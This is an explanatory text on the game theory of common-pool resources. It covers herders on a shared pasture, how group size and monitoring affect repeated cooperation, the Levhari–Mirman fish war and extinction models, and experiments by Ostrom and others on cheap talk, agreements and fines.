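Let N herders choose any herd size on the quadratic pasture. If they restrain, they graze 60 animals in total, or 60/N each. A herder who breaks the agreement picks his best response, and from then on everyone grazes the one-off equilibrium number. Substituting these payoffs into the formula gives a required discount factor of

(N + 1)²/((N + 1)² + 4N)

| Herders | Yearly earnings if all restrain | Best herd for one who overuses | His earnings that year | Yearly earnings afterwards | Discount factor needed |
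|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,600 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 720 | 36 | 1,296 | 400 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 360 | 33 | 1,089 | about 119 | 0.75 |

Breaking the agreement can raise a herder's earnings by an eighth in a group of two and triple them in a group of ten. The collapse afterwards is also worse in the larger group, but not by enough to offset the larger gain. With a hundred herders, the discount factor required to sustain the agreement is 0.96, and it approaches 1 as the group grows.

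Less patient herders can still restrain themselves to some extent. Ten herders with a discount factor of 0.6 cannot keep to six animals each, but they can keep to eight, which requires a discount factor of only 0.56. Each then earns 320 a year instead of 119. A model that allows only two herd sizes would exclude this compromise.

Group size has a different effect on the linear pasture. With damage of 2 from each extra animal, the required discount factor is 0.25 for three herders and 0.44 for ten, and it stays below 0.5 for any number of herders. A large group on that pasture needs hardly more patience than a medium-sized one, because the gain from adding an animal never exceeds 1, and each herder always loses 1 when everyone adds an animal.

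Larger groups, however, require more trust in each neighbour. Suppose ten herders share the linear pasture, each will hold back only until someone overuses it, and the discount factor is 0.75. Holding back in the first year is worth the risk if the chance that all nine others will do the same is at least 27%. If their decisions are independent, a herder has to be about 86% sure of each neighbour. With three herders, he has to be only a third sure of each.

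Cooperation may also survive some free riding. Suppose six of the ten herders agree not to add an animal as long as all six comply, while the other four always add one. The six earn 0.2 each, instead of the 0 they would get if everyone added an animal. If their discount factor is at least 0.8, none of them gains by leaving the agreement. The four free riders earn 1.2 each, so every herder would rather be one of them. Taylor points out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players can therefore contain a game of chicken, in which people compete to stay out of the group that cooperates.

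### Innocent neighbours and hidden animals

When only two herders share a pasture, each can target retaliation at the other, but in a group of ten, retaliation also harms herders who kept the agreement. If all ten go back to overgrazing after one breaks it, each of the other nine loses about 241 a year, the same amount as the offender. The nine may well prefer to tolerate one large herd, and an offender who expects this has little reason to stop.

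They also have to notice. In the two-herder game, suppose that a herder can overuse for L years before his neighbour finds out. He then collects the extra 200 in each of those years, and the condition becomes

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

A delay of two years raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.71, and a delay of three raises it to 0.79.

Small violations are especially hard to see. When ten herders keep six animals each, one who adds a seventh gains 53. The others see the value of an animal fall from 60 to 59, which a dry month could also cause. Even if they suspect cheating, they may not know whom to blame. They could retaliate for a while after any bad year, but then they would sometimes punish one another when everyone had kept the agreement. If they always excused a bad year, herders could gain by cheating.

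Taylor thinks the most important effect of group size to study is that conditional cooperation becomes harder as groups grow. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, likewise emphasises that what large groups can achieve depends on what information people have and which rewards and punishments are feasible. The fishers at Alanya have an advantage in both respects, because a fisher who finds an intruder at his site can confront him without spoiling the fishing for anyone else.

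Evidence on what happens when players can't directly see each other's choices comes mainly from two-player experiments. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe one by Feinberg and Snyder in which the experimenters sometimes replaced a player's payoff with a low one. Players cooperated 68% of the time if they learned afterwards which low payoffs were artificial, and only 21% of the time if they didn't. But only 16 people took part, and a later experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues found a smaller gap. Its players cooperated 61% of the time when they privately received a report of the other's choice that was wrong one time in ten, and 65% of the time when they saw the choice exactly.

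People are also more tolerant of defection when it may have been an accident. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had a computer randomly reverse some of the players' choices. Strategies that overlook a first defection, or return to cooperation after punishing one, accounted for about 74% of play with these errors and 47% without them.

### What the folk theorem allows

Restraint and overuse are only two of the possible equilibria of an open-ended game. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs they could reach together can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold him down to. (Game theorists knew the result before anyone published it, hence the name.)

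In the 30-or-40 game, a herder can always secure 1,600 by overusing. Some equilibria therefore give both herders 1,800, but others are quite unfair. If one herder keeps 40 animals every other year while his neighbour always keeps 30, they average roughly 1,900 and 1,650. With a discount factor of 0.9, the neighbour would accept this if the alternative were permanent overuse. However patient the herders are, both overusing every year remains an equilibrium, since neither gains by restraining alone.

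The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict it. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette quote Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, two economists who helped develop the theory, as complaining that it "does not make sharp predictions". If a village has kept its pasture in good condition for a century, the folk theorem can explain why nobody there now gains by overgrazing, but not why the next village, with the same grass and equally patient herders, ruined its pasture.

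### What players do

The political scientist Robert Axelrod held computer tournaments to find a successful strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the first, 14 game theorists submitted programs that played each other in pairs, and tit-for-tat won. It won again in a second tournament, which had 62 entries and games that ended at random, although the entrants knew the results of the first. Axelrod concluded that cooperation thrives when people reciprocate and the future matters enough to them.

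Taylor agrees with the conclusion but thinks the tournament is a poor model of collective action, which usually involves more than two people. On a shared pasture, a herder playing tit-for-tat cannot punish one neighbour's overuse without also hurting the others. Dal Bó and Fréchette caution that the plans that do well in a tournament may not be the ones people use.

Pooled data from 15 papers on two-player games cover 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued, and the chance of another round served as the discount factor. Participants played many such games with changing partners. The table shows how often they cooperated in the first round of a game.

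| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Retaliation is also the better plan against a partner equally likely to retaliate or always defect | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The theory is much better at predicting when cooperation will fail than when it will succeed. People learn to stop cooperating when cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, but only about half cooperate when it can be, even after a lot of practice. The third row adds a stricter requirement, called risk dominance, which the 30-or-40 pasture meets if the discount factor is at least 0.6.

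Repetition increases cooperation more when people have experience with repeated games. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% increases cooperation by about 14 percentage points in the first repeated game and 61 in the fifteenth. Early experiments therefore understated the effect of repetition, because people played only one repeated game under each set of conditions.

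One of the pooled experiments used a game equivalent to the 30-or-40 pasture. In Kagel and Schley (2013), *How economic rewards affect cooperation reconsidered*, 114 students played for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same as in the first prisoner's dilemma table above. Multiplying these by 100 and adding 1,500 gives the herders' payoffs. The chance of another round was 0.75. Students cooperated 57.8% of the time when the experimenters wrote the payoffs in hundreds and 65.4% when they wrote them in single digits, a difference that could easily be chance. With so many partners willing to cooperate, anyone who always defected probably earned less than they could have.

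Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo tested a game with the same continuation chance and the same temptation to defect, but the lone cooperator's loss was 16 times as large. On the pasture, the lone cooperator would earn nothing instead of 1,500. Dal Bó and Fréchette report very little cooperation in that game. The formula for permanent retaliation gives the same result for both games, so the difference in cooperation supports their view that people worry about being the only one to cooperate. Only 20 people played the second version, but the pooled data show the same pattern.

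In most studies, a known end also reduces cooperation. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared open-ended games with games of a fixed length and found more cooperation in the open-ended ones. Lugovskyy and colleagues found no difference in average contributions to a public good, but contributions fell more steeply between the first and last rounds when players knew how long the game would last. In prisoner's dilemmas of known length, players often cooperate early on and then almost all defect in the final round, so they evidently don't reason backward from the last round all the way to the first.

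Most players seem to cooperate for the sake of later rounds. Reuben and Suetens let players make separate choices depending on whether the current round was the last, and players defected more often if it was. Dreber and colleagues found that people who gave away more money in a separate task cooperated more only in repeated games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. The conditional cooperation that Gächter and colleagues measured may therefore matter most when people meet only once or expect to part soon.

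People don't follow the textbook strategy even when they know how the other player will respond, either. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play against a computer that they knew would retaliate permanently if they defected. The required discount factor was 0.5, as on the pasture. Among students in the main laboratory experiment, first-round cooperation rose from 10% when the chance of another round was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7. Yet across all the samples, only 1–3% of people made the best choice every time. About half of the students in the main experiment cooperated at least once after triggering the retaliation, when cooperating could no longer help them. Others defected in a round that they guessed would be the last.

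Larger groups do worse, as the calculation about trust suggests. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, ran open-ended games in which the group succeeded only if every member cooperated. Lasting cooperation fell considerably when they increased the group from two to four. It did not change significantly when they also reduced the gain from defecting by enough to offset the extra uncertainty. People cooperated less in groups of four where any two cooperators were enough than in pairs where both had to cooperate, even though success should have been easier. This was because each member of the larger group could hope that two of the others would cooperate.

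Larger groups might also cooperate less because cooperation requires more patience, as on the quadratic pasture. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, ruled out this explanation by choosing payoffs that kept the required discount factor the same for groups of two to nine. Cooperation still declined as groups grew, and it fell sharply when players could choose any level between full cooperation and full defection. In theory, impatient herders can use intermediate herd sizes to agree on partial restraint, but these players mostly used the intermediate options to undercut one another.

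## What changes when the resource can run down?

If a pasture's grass recovers fully every winter, a year of overuse does no lasting harm. Fish, forests and most real pastures recover more slowly, so what people take this year affects what they can take next year. Game theorists call this a dynamic game. It isn't a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs change between rounds depending on what the players have done.

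### Thinner grass

Suppose two herders can each keep 30 or 40 animals. Each animal is normally worth 120 minus the total number grazing. If more than 60 animals grazed the year before, the grass is thinner and each animal is worth 115 minus the total. A year with 60 animals or fewer restores the grass. The table also shows a more fragile pasture, where the value after a year of overuse is 105 minus the total.

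| State of the grass | Overusing alone (T) | Both restraining (R) | Both overusing (P) | Restraining alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,500 |
| Thin | 1,800 | 1,650 | 1,400 | 1,350 |
| Very thin | 1,400 | 1,350 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

A herder who overuses full grass alone still gains 200 that year. But the next year he earns 1,650 instead of 1,800, even if his neighbour forgives him and both restrain themselves. If his neighbour retaliates permanently, the herder earns only 1,400 in every later year. The discount factor needed to deter him therefore falls from a half to a third.

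Retaliation also costs the neighbour more, 400 a year instead of 200, so he has a stronger reason to stop. On the fragile pasture he may not retaliate at all. If the grass is very thin and the offender still keeps 40 animals, the neighbour earns 1,050 by keeping 30 and 1,000 by keeping 40. A year on very thin grass is a game of chicken, and the herder who caused the damage can profit from his neighbour's restraint.

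### The fish war

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980), written when international disputes over fishing rights were frequent, contains the best-known dynamic model of a commons. Two countries fish the same stock, which is measured as a fraction of its size without fishing. If they leave an amount L in the sea, the stock next year is L raised to the power a, where a is between 0 and 1. For example, if a = 0.5 and they leave 0.25, the stock grows to 0.5. The stock regrows more slowly when a is higher.

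Each country values its catch at the logarithm of its size, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one. Its discount factor is b. It bases its catch only on the current stock, not on what the other country did before, which rules out threats.

If a country leaves 1% more fish, the stock is about a% larger next year, a²% larger the year after, and so on, and its catches grow in proportion. Weighted by b, b² and so on, these gains add up to ab/(1 − ab). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the sum is about 0.82, so a country does best to leave about 0.82 fish in the sea for every fish it catches itself.

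A joint manager applies this ratio to the whole catch and leaves 45% of the stock. Two rivals each apply it only to their own catch, so each takes about 35.5%, which leaves 29%. In general, joint management leaves a share ab and two rivals leave ab/(2 − ab), as Masoudi and Santugini (2014) also derive in *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand*.

Neither country has a dominant strategy, because each country's best catch is 55% of whatever the other leaves. If one keeps to its half of the joint catch, 27.5% of the stock, the other's best catch is about 40% of the stock. The fish war is therefore more like the quadratic pasture than a prisoner's dilemma.

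In the long run, the stock settles at the share left in the sea raised to the power a/(1 − a). Zaccour (2023), in *Governance, strategic interactions and game theory*, gives this formula for any number of users. When a = 0.5, the power is 1, so the long-run stocks equal the shares left in the sea, 0.45 and 0.29. The table shows what happens if two countries that managed the stock jointly begin to compete.

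| Year of competition | Stock | Each country's catch | Each country's catch if they had continued joint management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.160 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.361 | 0.128 | 0.124 |
| 3 | 0.324 | 0.115 | 0.124 |
| 4 | 0.307 | 0.109 | 0.124 |
| Long run | 0.290 | 0.103 | 0.124 |

Both countries catch more for two years and less in every year after that. In the long run they take a larger share of a smaller stock and land about 17% fewer fish. This gets much worse with more countries. By Zaccour's formula, five countries would leave 14% of the stock and ten would leave less than 8%.

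The order in which the countries fish matters too. If one always fishes first, it takes 55% of the stock and the other takes 55% of what remains, leaving about 20%. *Fishing is not an easy game* (Da Costa, 2025) reports this result from the original paper. In the long run the leader catches 0.111 a year, which is more than it would catch by competing on equal terms but less than half of the joint catch. The follower catches 0.050.

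Expectations about the future can also increase fishing now. Masoudi and Santugini let each country's demand for fish change over time. A country that expects its own demand to grow catches less today to save fish for later. If it expects its rival's demand to grow, it catches more, because fewer of the fish it leaves will remain when it wants them. Under joint management, both countries would catch less today in either case.

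### Two fishers and no profit

Two rivals in the fish war still catch most of what they could have caught by cooperating. In the model that Diekert describes, however, two equal fishers are enough to eliminate all profit. Gordon's model produces that result only under open access, and two herders on the quadratic pasture lose just a ninth of what the land could earn.

In Diekert's model, fishers sell at a fixed price and can change their effort at any moment. Each unit of effort costs the same but catches fewer fish when the stock is low. A sole owner would let a small stock grow to its most profitable size, quickly fish a larger one down to that size, and then catch only what grows back. Two fishers might agree to do the same, but each would gain by fishing harder while the other held back. They therefore deplete the stock until catching a fish costs as much as the fish is worth.

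Suppose a fish sells for 10 and costs 2/S to catch, where S is the stock as a fraction of its unfished size. Two equal fishers reduce the stock to 0.2, where each fish costs 10 to catch. If one of them is less efficient and pays 3/S, he stops fishing when the stock reaches 0.3. The efficient fisher then has the fishery to himself, so reducing the stock further would only lower his own profits. But if he let it recover, his rival would come back. So he holds it at 0.3 and earns about 3.3 on each fish.

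The most efficient fisher would earn more without the rival. If the stock, S, grows by S(1 − S) a year, he makes 0.7 a year with the stock at 0.3, while a very patient sole owner would hold it at 0.6 and make 1.6. Adding a third, even less efficient fisher doesn't change the eventual outcome, because the most efficient one still has to keep the stock low enough to exclude the second. Diekert concludes that with unequal costs, all the profit disappears only as the number of fishers approaches infinity.

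The two models differ mainly in how quickly users can respond to each other and how much they value a larger catch. Countries in the fish war choose once a season, and each additional fish is worth less to them than the last. Diekert's fishers can take what another has just left at any moment, and every fish sells for the same price. A patrolled fishery with short seasons is probably closer to the fish war, while a fleet with spare boats and a large export market is probably closer to Diekert's model.

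### Exhaustion by a sole owner

*Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973) showed that even a sole owner, with no rivals, may deliberately exhaust a resource that grows slowly enough. Suppose a whale population is worth $10 million and grows by 3% a year. An owner who catches only the growth earns $300,000 a year. If he catches all the whales at once and invests the money at 5%, he earns $500,000 a year.

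Clark argued that this could be true of blue whales, but it depends on more than slow growth. If whales become harder to find as their numbers fall, catching the last ones may cost more than they are worth. An owner may also do better to wait if the price of whales is rising. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, considered an owner whose benefits don't rise in a straight line with the catch. When the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is still the most profitable plan, but only if the stock starts out small. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, added that if a population can't survive below some minimum size, an owner who starts with a small enough stock will exhaust it whatever the interest rate.

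A depleted fishery is therefore not proof of a collective action failure. Measuring the damage from rivalry requires comparing the stock with what a single owner would have left. If a is 0.95 in the fish war instead of 0.5, so that fish grow back very slowly, a single owner eventually reduces the stock to about 5% of its unfished size, while two rivals reduce it to 0.4%. Rivalry makes the depletion much worse, but most of the decline would have happened without it.

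Fish in that model can never die out, because a very small stock always grows back quickly. Levhari and Mirman also considered fish that multiply by a constant factor r each year, however many there are. With b = 0.9, joint managers leave 90% of the stock and two rivals leave about 82%. If r is 1.15, the stock grows by 3.5% a year under joint management but shrinks by 6% a year under rivalry, until it is gone. Da Costa gives the general condition. With b = 0.9, rivalry causes the extinction only if r is between about 1.11 and 1.22. Below that range the stock dies out even under joint management, and above it the stock survives under rivalry too.

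Clark's owner maximises his own profit, so his plan may still be bad for people who value living whales or who will be born after the whales are gone. But an agreement among whalers would not help those people, because the whalers have nothing to gain from conserving the whales.

### Punishing a cheat without losing the stock

Where joint management would preserve the resource, users may be able to enforce it with threats. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let the countries in the fish war respond to each other's past catches and found that threats could make both better off. If each threatens to compete permanently once the other cheats, then with a = 0.5, joint management is an equilibrium when b is at least about 0.55. That is close to the 0.53 that two herders on the quadratic pasture need. Cave also found that repeated or severe cheating limits how much cooperation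 is possible afterwards.

Permanent competition is a wasteful punishment if a natural fall in yield can trigger it, as the review *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) warns. In *Cooperation in the Commons* (2006), Polasky, Tarui and colleagues designed a temporary punishment for a renewable resource.

In Diekert's fishery, the fishers begin by keeping the stock at its most profitable size and sharing the profit. If one of them takes more, he must then fish hard at a loss until he has lost exactly what he gained by cheating. In the example above, he would lose money on every fish once the stock was below 0.2. At 0.15, a fish that sells for 10 costs about 13.3 to catch. After this punishment, everyone stops fishing until the stock has recovered, and then they go back to sharing the profit.

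As with the one-year punishment on the pasture, the cheat does best by accepting his loss, and the others have no reason to spare him. Diekert lists three conditions: cooperation must be profitable enough, there must not be too many fishers, and they must not discount the future too heavily. The speed of regrowth also matters, because a slow recovery delays the reward for accepting the punishment.

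Tarui, Mason and colleagues (2008) extended this approach to users who can't observe one another's actions. They again recommend a harsh punishment followed by forgiveness, which they say is consistent with behavior in experiments and in case studies of common property.

Other punishments put less pressure on the stock. Rettieva's *Cooperation in Bioresource Management Problems* describes a scheme in which a central authority divides the water between two fishers and shrinks the territory of one who takes too much. This punishes the cheat without requiring the other fisher to overfish. But the scheme needs an authority that can measure catches and keep boats out, while the fishers in Polasky's model manage without one.

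A regulator can also threaten to stop all fishing. In a version of the fish war by Dahmouni, Parilina and Zaccour, nobody may fish once the stock falls to a set level, and the ban lasts until the fish recover. Restraint is an equilibrium if staying just above that level is at least as profitable for users as fishing hard and waiting out the ban.

How long they have to wait depends on the species. Without fishing, a stock at 20% of its natural size needs three years to pass 70% if a is 0.5, but 30 years if a is 0.95. Zaccour's real example is Canadian cod. Foreign boats took 85% of the catch in 1968, and Canada excluded them from its waters in 1977, but it still had to stop cod fishing in 1992. A 2020 study he cites projected that the stock would recover fully only by 2030.

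### When one act of overuse ends the game

Some resources run out before anyone can be punished for overusing them. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) presents a game in which two users share a resource until one or both exhaust it. If only one exhausts it, that user gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both do, each gets 2. As long as both hold back, each receives a smaller payoff every round.

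Suppose each user receives 1 per round while both restrain themselves, and the discount factor is 0.9. Permanent restraint by both is then worth 10 to each user, more than the 5 he could grab. But if he expects the other to grab, he does better to grab too. This is an assurance game, and a user should restrain himself if he thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other always will. If the discount factor is 0.75, permanent restraint is worth only 4. The users are then in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither can punish the other in a later round for cheating.

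Restraint also fails here when users know the end date, even with a discount factor of 0.9. In the last round, each user prefers 5 to 1, so both grab, and restraint unravels back to the first round, as it does under the herders' ten-year lease. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) proposes that users facing a known end pay deposits, which they forfeit if anyone breaks the agreement. The paper analyzes games with fixed payoffs and argues that deposits should also work for a renewable resource. But if one user can destroy the resource in a single round, the deposit would have to outweigh everything he could grab.

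### When damage helps cooperation

*Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, 2018) models less drastic damage. In its two-player game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player a benefit of 2 when the resource is in good condition, or 1.2 when it is in poor condition. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in either condition. If both players cooperate, the resource is in good condition in the next round, and if either defects, it is in poor condition.

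The simulation had 100 players, who met repeatedly and tended to copy those who earned more. Cooperation remained low when the resource stayed in the same condition, whether good or poor, but the population moved quickly towards full cooperation when the resource's condition depended on the players' choices.

They trace this success to a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. Suppose two players follow it and one defects once. He gains 1 immediately. Both then defect in the next round, so he loses the 1 he would have earned from cooperation. They cooperate again in the third round, but the resource is still in poor condition, so he earns 0.2 instead of 1. In total, he loses 1.8 after gaining 1. If the resource were always in good condition, he would lose only 1 and break even.

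A resource that can be damaged doesn't always encourage cooperation, though. Hilbe and colleagues tried all eight fixed rules in which the players' latest choices alone determine whether the resource is good or poor. Cooperation evolved only under the two rules in which mutual cooperation led to the good condition and mutual defection to the poor one. Those two rules differed only in which condition followed when just one player defected. If the resource recovers even when everyone overuses it, or stays poor even when everyone holds back, its condition gives nobody a reason to cooperate.

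The timing of the damage also matters. In a four-player version, players cooperated 90% of the time if any defection immediately reduced the resource to its worst condition, between 68% and 77% if the damage was gradual or delayed, and 15% if there was no damage. Many real resources deteriorate slowly and without much visible warning, so 90% is an optimistic estimate for them.

Cooperation also requires users to look ahead. In models where people consider only their current payoffs and defection always pays more, cooperation dies out even if it would improve the resource. Most of the simulations instead give future rounds as much weight as the present one. Real herders with debts or an uncertain lease would fall somewhere in between. Because the players are simulated, the results show which strategies can spread by imitation, not how often people would use them.

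In other models, the resource and people's behaviour keep changing in response to each other. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026), heavy use becomes more attractive as the resource improves. Whether the resource survives depends on the incentives people face when it is nearly depleted. If these favour light use strongly enough, the resource settles at a stable level. If they are weaker, it may swing between good and bad conditions indefinitely, or collapse. A fishery that has recovered once may therefore be partway through a cycle and decline again.

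*Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) predicts that cooperation is most stable when the resource grows back fast enough for people to see the benefit of restraint, when overuse does noticeable harm later, and when penalties are moderate. Very severe penalties can make partners withdraw. Polasky and colleagues recommend harsh punishment because they assume fully rational users, whom the threat alone deters. People who make mistakes would actually suffer those punishments, which is a good reason to prefer milder ones.

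Cole, Epstein and McGinnis (2014), in *Digging deeper into Hardin's pasture*, expect people to be most willing to manage a resource together when it recovers at a moderate speed. If it recovers very slowly, the benefits of restraint are too distant to matter much to them. If it recovers very quickly, they can usually take what they want without agreeing on anything.

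## Can talk without enforcement prevent overuse?

Herders who want to manage a pasture together usually start by talking about it. Economists call this cheap talk if it binds no one and doesn't directly affect anyone's payoffs. In theory, whether cheap talk helps depends on which game the herders are playing.

### Promises in different games

Suppose two herders can each keep 30 or 40 animals for a single season, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. Both promise to keep 30. Each expects to gain 200 by keeping 40 instead if he believes his neighbour's promise, and 100 if he doesn't, so both break their promises. The promises also carry no information, because a herder earns more if his neighbour keeps 30, whatever he intends to do himself, and so would promise restraint whether or not he meant it.

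Talk could still help if it revealed people's real plans. Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk*, model players who may learn each other's strategies in conversation. Suppose each herder is expected to keep 30 animals unless he detects that his neighbour plans to keep 40. A herder who secretly plans to keep 40 earns 2,000 if he goes undetected and 1,600 if he is detected. He does better to plan honestly to keep 30 if the chance of detection is more than a half. But this works only if he settles on a plan before the conversation and can't change it afterwards, because otherwise he would still keep 40.

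In an assurance game, people want to keep a promise once the other side believes it. An example is the village where a herder loses standing worth 250 if he alone overuses the pasture. If his neighbour trusts him and keeps 30 animals, the herder does best to keep his word.

The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted in 1990 that this is enough. A herder in that village who plans to keep 40 animals earns 1,750 if his neighbour keeps 30 and 1,600 if his neighbour also keeps 40. Even he has a reason to promise restraint, so his neighbour learns nothing from the promise. The objection is weaker if the grass fails whenever more than 60 animals graze. A herder who keeps 40 then earns 400 whether his neighbour keeps 30 or 40, so he gains nothing by lying. On most pastures, though, an overuser benefits from other people's restraint.

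The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still do a lot to bring players to the better equilibrium. Stag hunt experiments conflict in some details but consistently show that communication improves coordination. A slight dislike of lying might explain this. Demichelis and Weibull (2008) showed that if players prefer honesty when lying gains them nothing, only the best equilibrium is evolutionarily stable. Yuval Heller objects that this result comes from a sudden jump in the players' preferences, not from the slight dislike of lying itself.

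In the game of chicken, talk can settle who will overuse the resource. If two herders who can each keep 30 or 55 animals agree that one will keep 55 and the other 30, neither gains by breaking the agreement. But both want to keep 55. If they toss a coin to decide who does, each earns 1,487.50 on average, less than the 1,650 each would expect from choosing at random without talking.

The two herders could do better by asking a neutral neighbour to draw lots and tell each of them privately how many animals to keep. Two times out of three, he tells both to keep 30. Otherwise, he picks one at random to keep 55 and tells the other to keep 30. A herder who hears "30" faces a one-in-five chance that the other has heard "55", which is just enough risk to stop him from keeping 55 himself. Each then earns about 1,696 on average, without any enforcement. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

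In a threshold game, talking also lets a group assign roles. In Bovens's example of 11 supporters and a proposal that needs seven votes, the group could name seven people to vote. Each of the seven then knows that the proposal fails without him, so he votes if winning is worth more to him than the cost of voting. Without the list, winning might have to be worth several times the cost. In 1983, Alphons van de Kragt and colleagues called a group that is just large enough to succeed the "minimal contributing set". The weakness of naming one is that every supporter would rather be among the four who can stay at home.

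If people play repeatedly with no known end, restraint may already be an equilibrium, and talk can help them choose it. Herders can agree on how many animals each may keep, what counts as cheating and how long to punish it. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) works out how patient players must be to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they can talk first. The two usual requirements are that cooperation can be an equilibrium and that it is the safer plan. His requirement differs from both, and it helped predict cooperation in his experiments.

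### Prisoners apart, herders together

Daniel Cole and Peter Grossman argued in 2010 that the pasture is not a prisoner's dilemma, because herders can talk to each other. They think defection is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma because the police keep the prisoners from communicating and cooperating. Herders can make arrangements that change their payoffs, so overuse isn't always dominant, and their problem is closer to an assurance game.

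Confession is dominant because of the sentences the prisoners face, not because they are separated. If the police put both prisoners in one cell and let them talk all night, the possible sentences would stay the same, and each prisoner would still get a shorter one by confessing, whatever his partner did.

The second half of Cole and Grossman's case is better, because talk lets people agree on new rules and penalties. Suppose the two herders agree that anyone who keeps 40 animals must pay the other 250. If only one herder overuses, he now gets 1,750, less than the 1,800 he would get by restraining. The other gets 1,750 after compensation, more than the 1,600 he would get if he overused too. Restraint is therefore the dominant strategy, and neither herder needs to trust the other to restrain himself.

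The herders do need to trust each other to pay the fine. If the offender can refuse, his promise to pay 250 is no more binding than his promise to keep 30 animals. Someone has to collect the money, and in a larger group everyone would prefer to leave that job to somebody else. The herders have then replaced one collective action problem with another, although the second may be easier to solve if collecting a fine takes little effort.

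Cole and Grossman are therefore right that herders can often escape a prisoner's dilemma by changing it, as Ostrom had also argued, but wrong to conclude that the pasture was never a prisoner's dilemma. In a later paper, Cole and colleagues accept that the outcome may still resemble that of a prisoner's dilemma, depending on trust and communication.

### Agreements, fines and both

Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this in the laboratory with agreements alone, fines alone, and both together. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) gives the design and main results.

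In each round, eight players received either 10 or 25 tokens apiece and divided them between a shared pool and an alternative that paid a fixed return. If earnings are measured relative to the fixed return, this is the quadratic pasture with eight herders and 72 in place of 120. The group earns the most when it invests 36 tokens in the pool in total. In equilibrium each player invests 8, for a total of 64, and the group gets only 39% of the possible gain.

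Theory predicts that neither the number of tokens nor talk will affect how much players use. The equilibrium is 8 tokens each whether players have 10 or 25. Each round has only one equilibrium and the number of rounds is limited, so the argument about the herders' ten-year lease applies too.

In the experiments that allowed talk, players discussed the game face to face and then made their decisions privately. The experimenters did not enforce any agreement. The table shows how much of the possible gain the groups obtained on average.

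| What players could do | Tokens each | Share of possible gain | Share left after paying for fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | 10 | 34% | – |
| Talk before every round | 10 | 99% | – |
| No talk | 25 | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 25 | 55% | – |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 73% | – |
| Fine one another, no talk | 25 | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines that the experimenters imposed | 25 | 85% | 67% |
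| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 25 | 93% | 90% |

With 10 tokens each, groups that could talk before every round did almost as well as a single owner would have. They typically worked out the total that earned the most and then agreed on how to divide it. In another version, players could talk only if enough of them volunteered money to pay for it, which is itself a threshold problem. They still obtained about 80% of the possible gain.

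Talk was less effective when players had 25 tokens. They broke their agreements 25% of the time after a single discussion and 13% of the time when they could talk before every round. The larger endowment makes cheating more profitable. If the others invest only their shares of the total that is best for the group, a player with 10 tokens can almost double his gain from the pool by investing all of them. A player with 25 tokens can raise his gain to about two and a half times as much by investing 20. Ostrom compares the two cases to farmers cutting trees with handsaws and with chainsaws.

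The size of the improvement also depends on which baseline is used. For the experiments without talk, Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, gives different figures of 37% with 10 tokens and −3% with 25. By those figures, players with 25 tokens would have earned slightly more by leaving the pool alone.

### Fines without an agreement

To test fines, the experimenters first had players play ten rounds without them. After that, players could see how much each of the others, identified only by a computer number, had invested, and could pay a fee to reduce someone's earnings. Game theory predicts that nobody will pay, because in the last round imposing a fine costs money and can no longer influence anyone.

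Players imposed many fines, mostly on those who had invested heavily, and they imposed more when fining was cheap. Some seemed to be taking revenge on people they suspected of having fined them. The fines reduced overuse and raised the gain from 21% to 37%, but only 9% was left after the cost of the fines, so the players would have been better off without the power to punish.

The same power to fine was valuable after even one discussion, because players then knew what they had agreed to and could tell a cheat from someone who merely had a different idea of how much to invest. Groups that voted to adopt fines did best, breaking their agreements only 4% of the time and keeping 90% of the possible gain.

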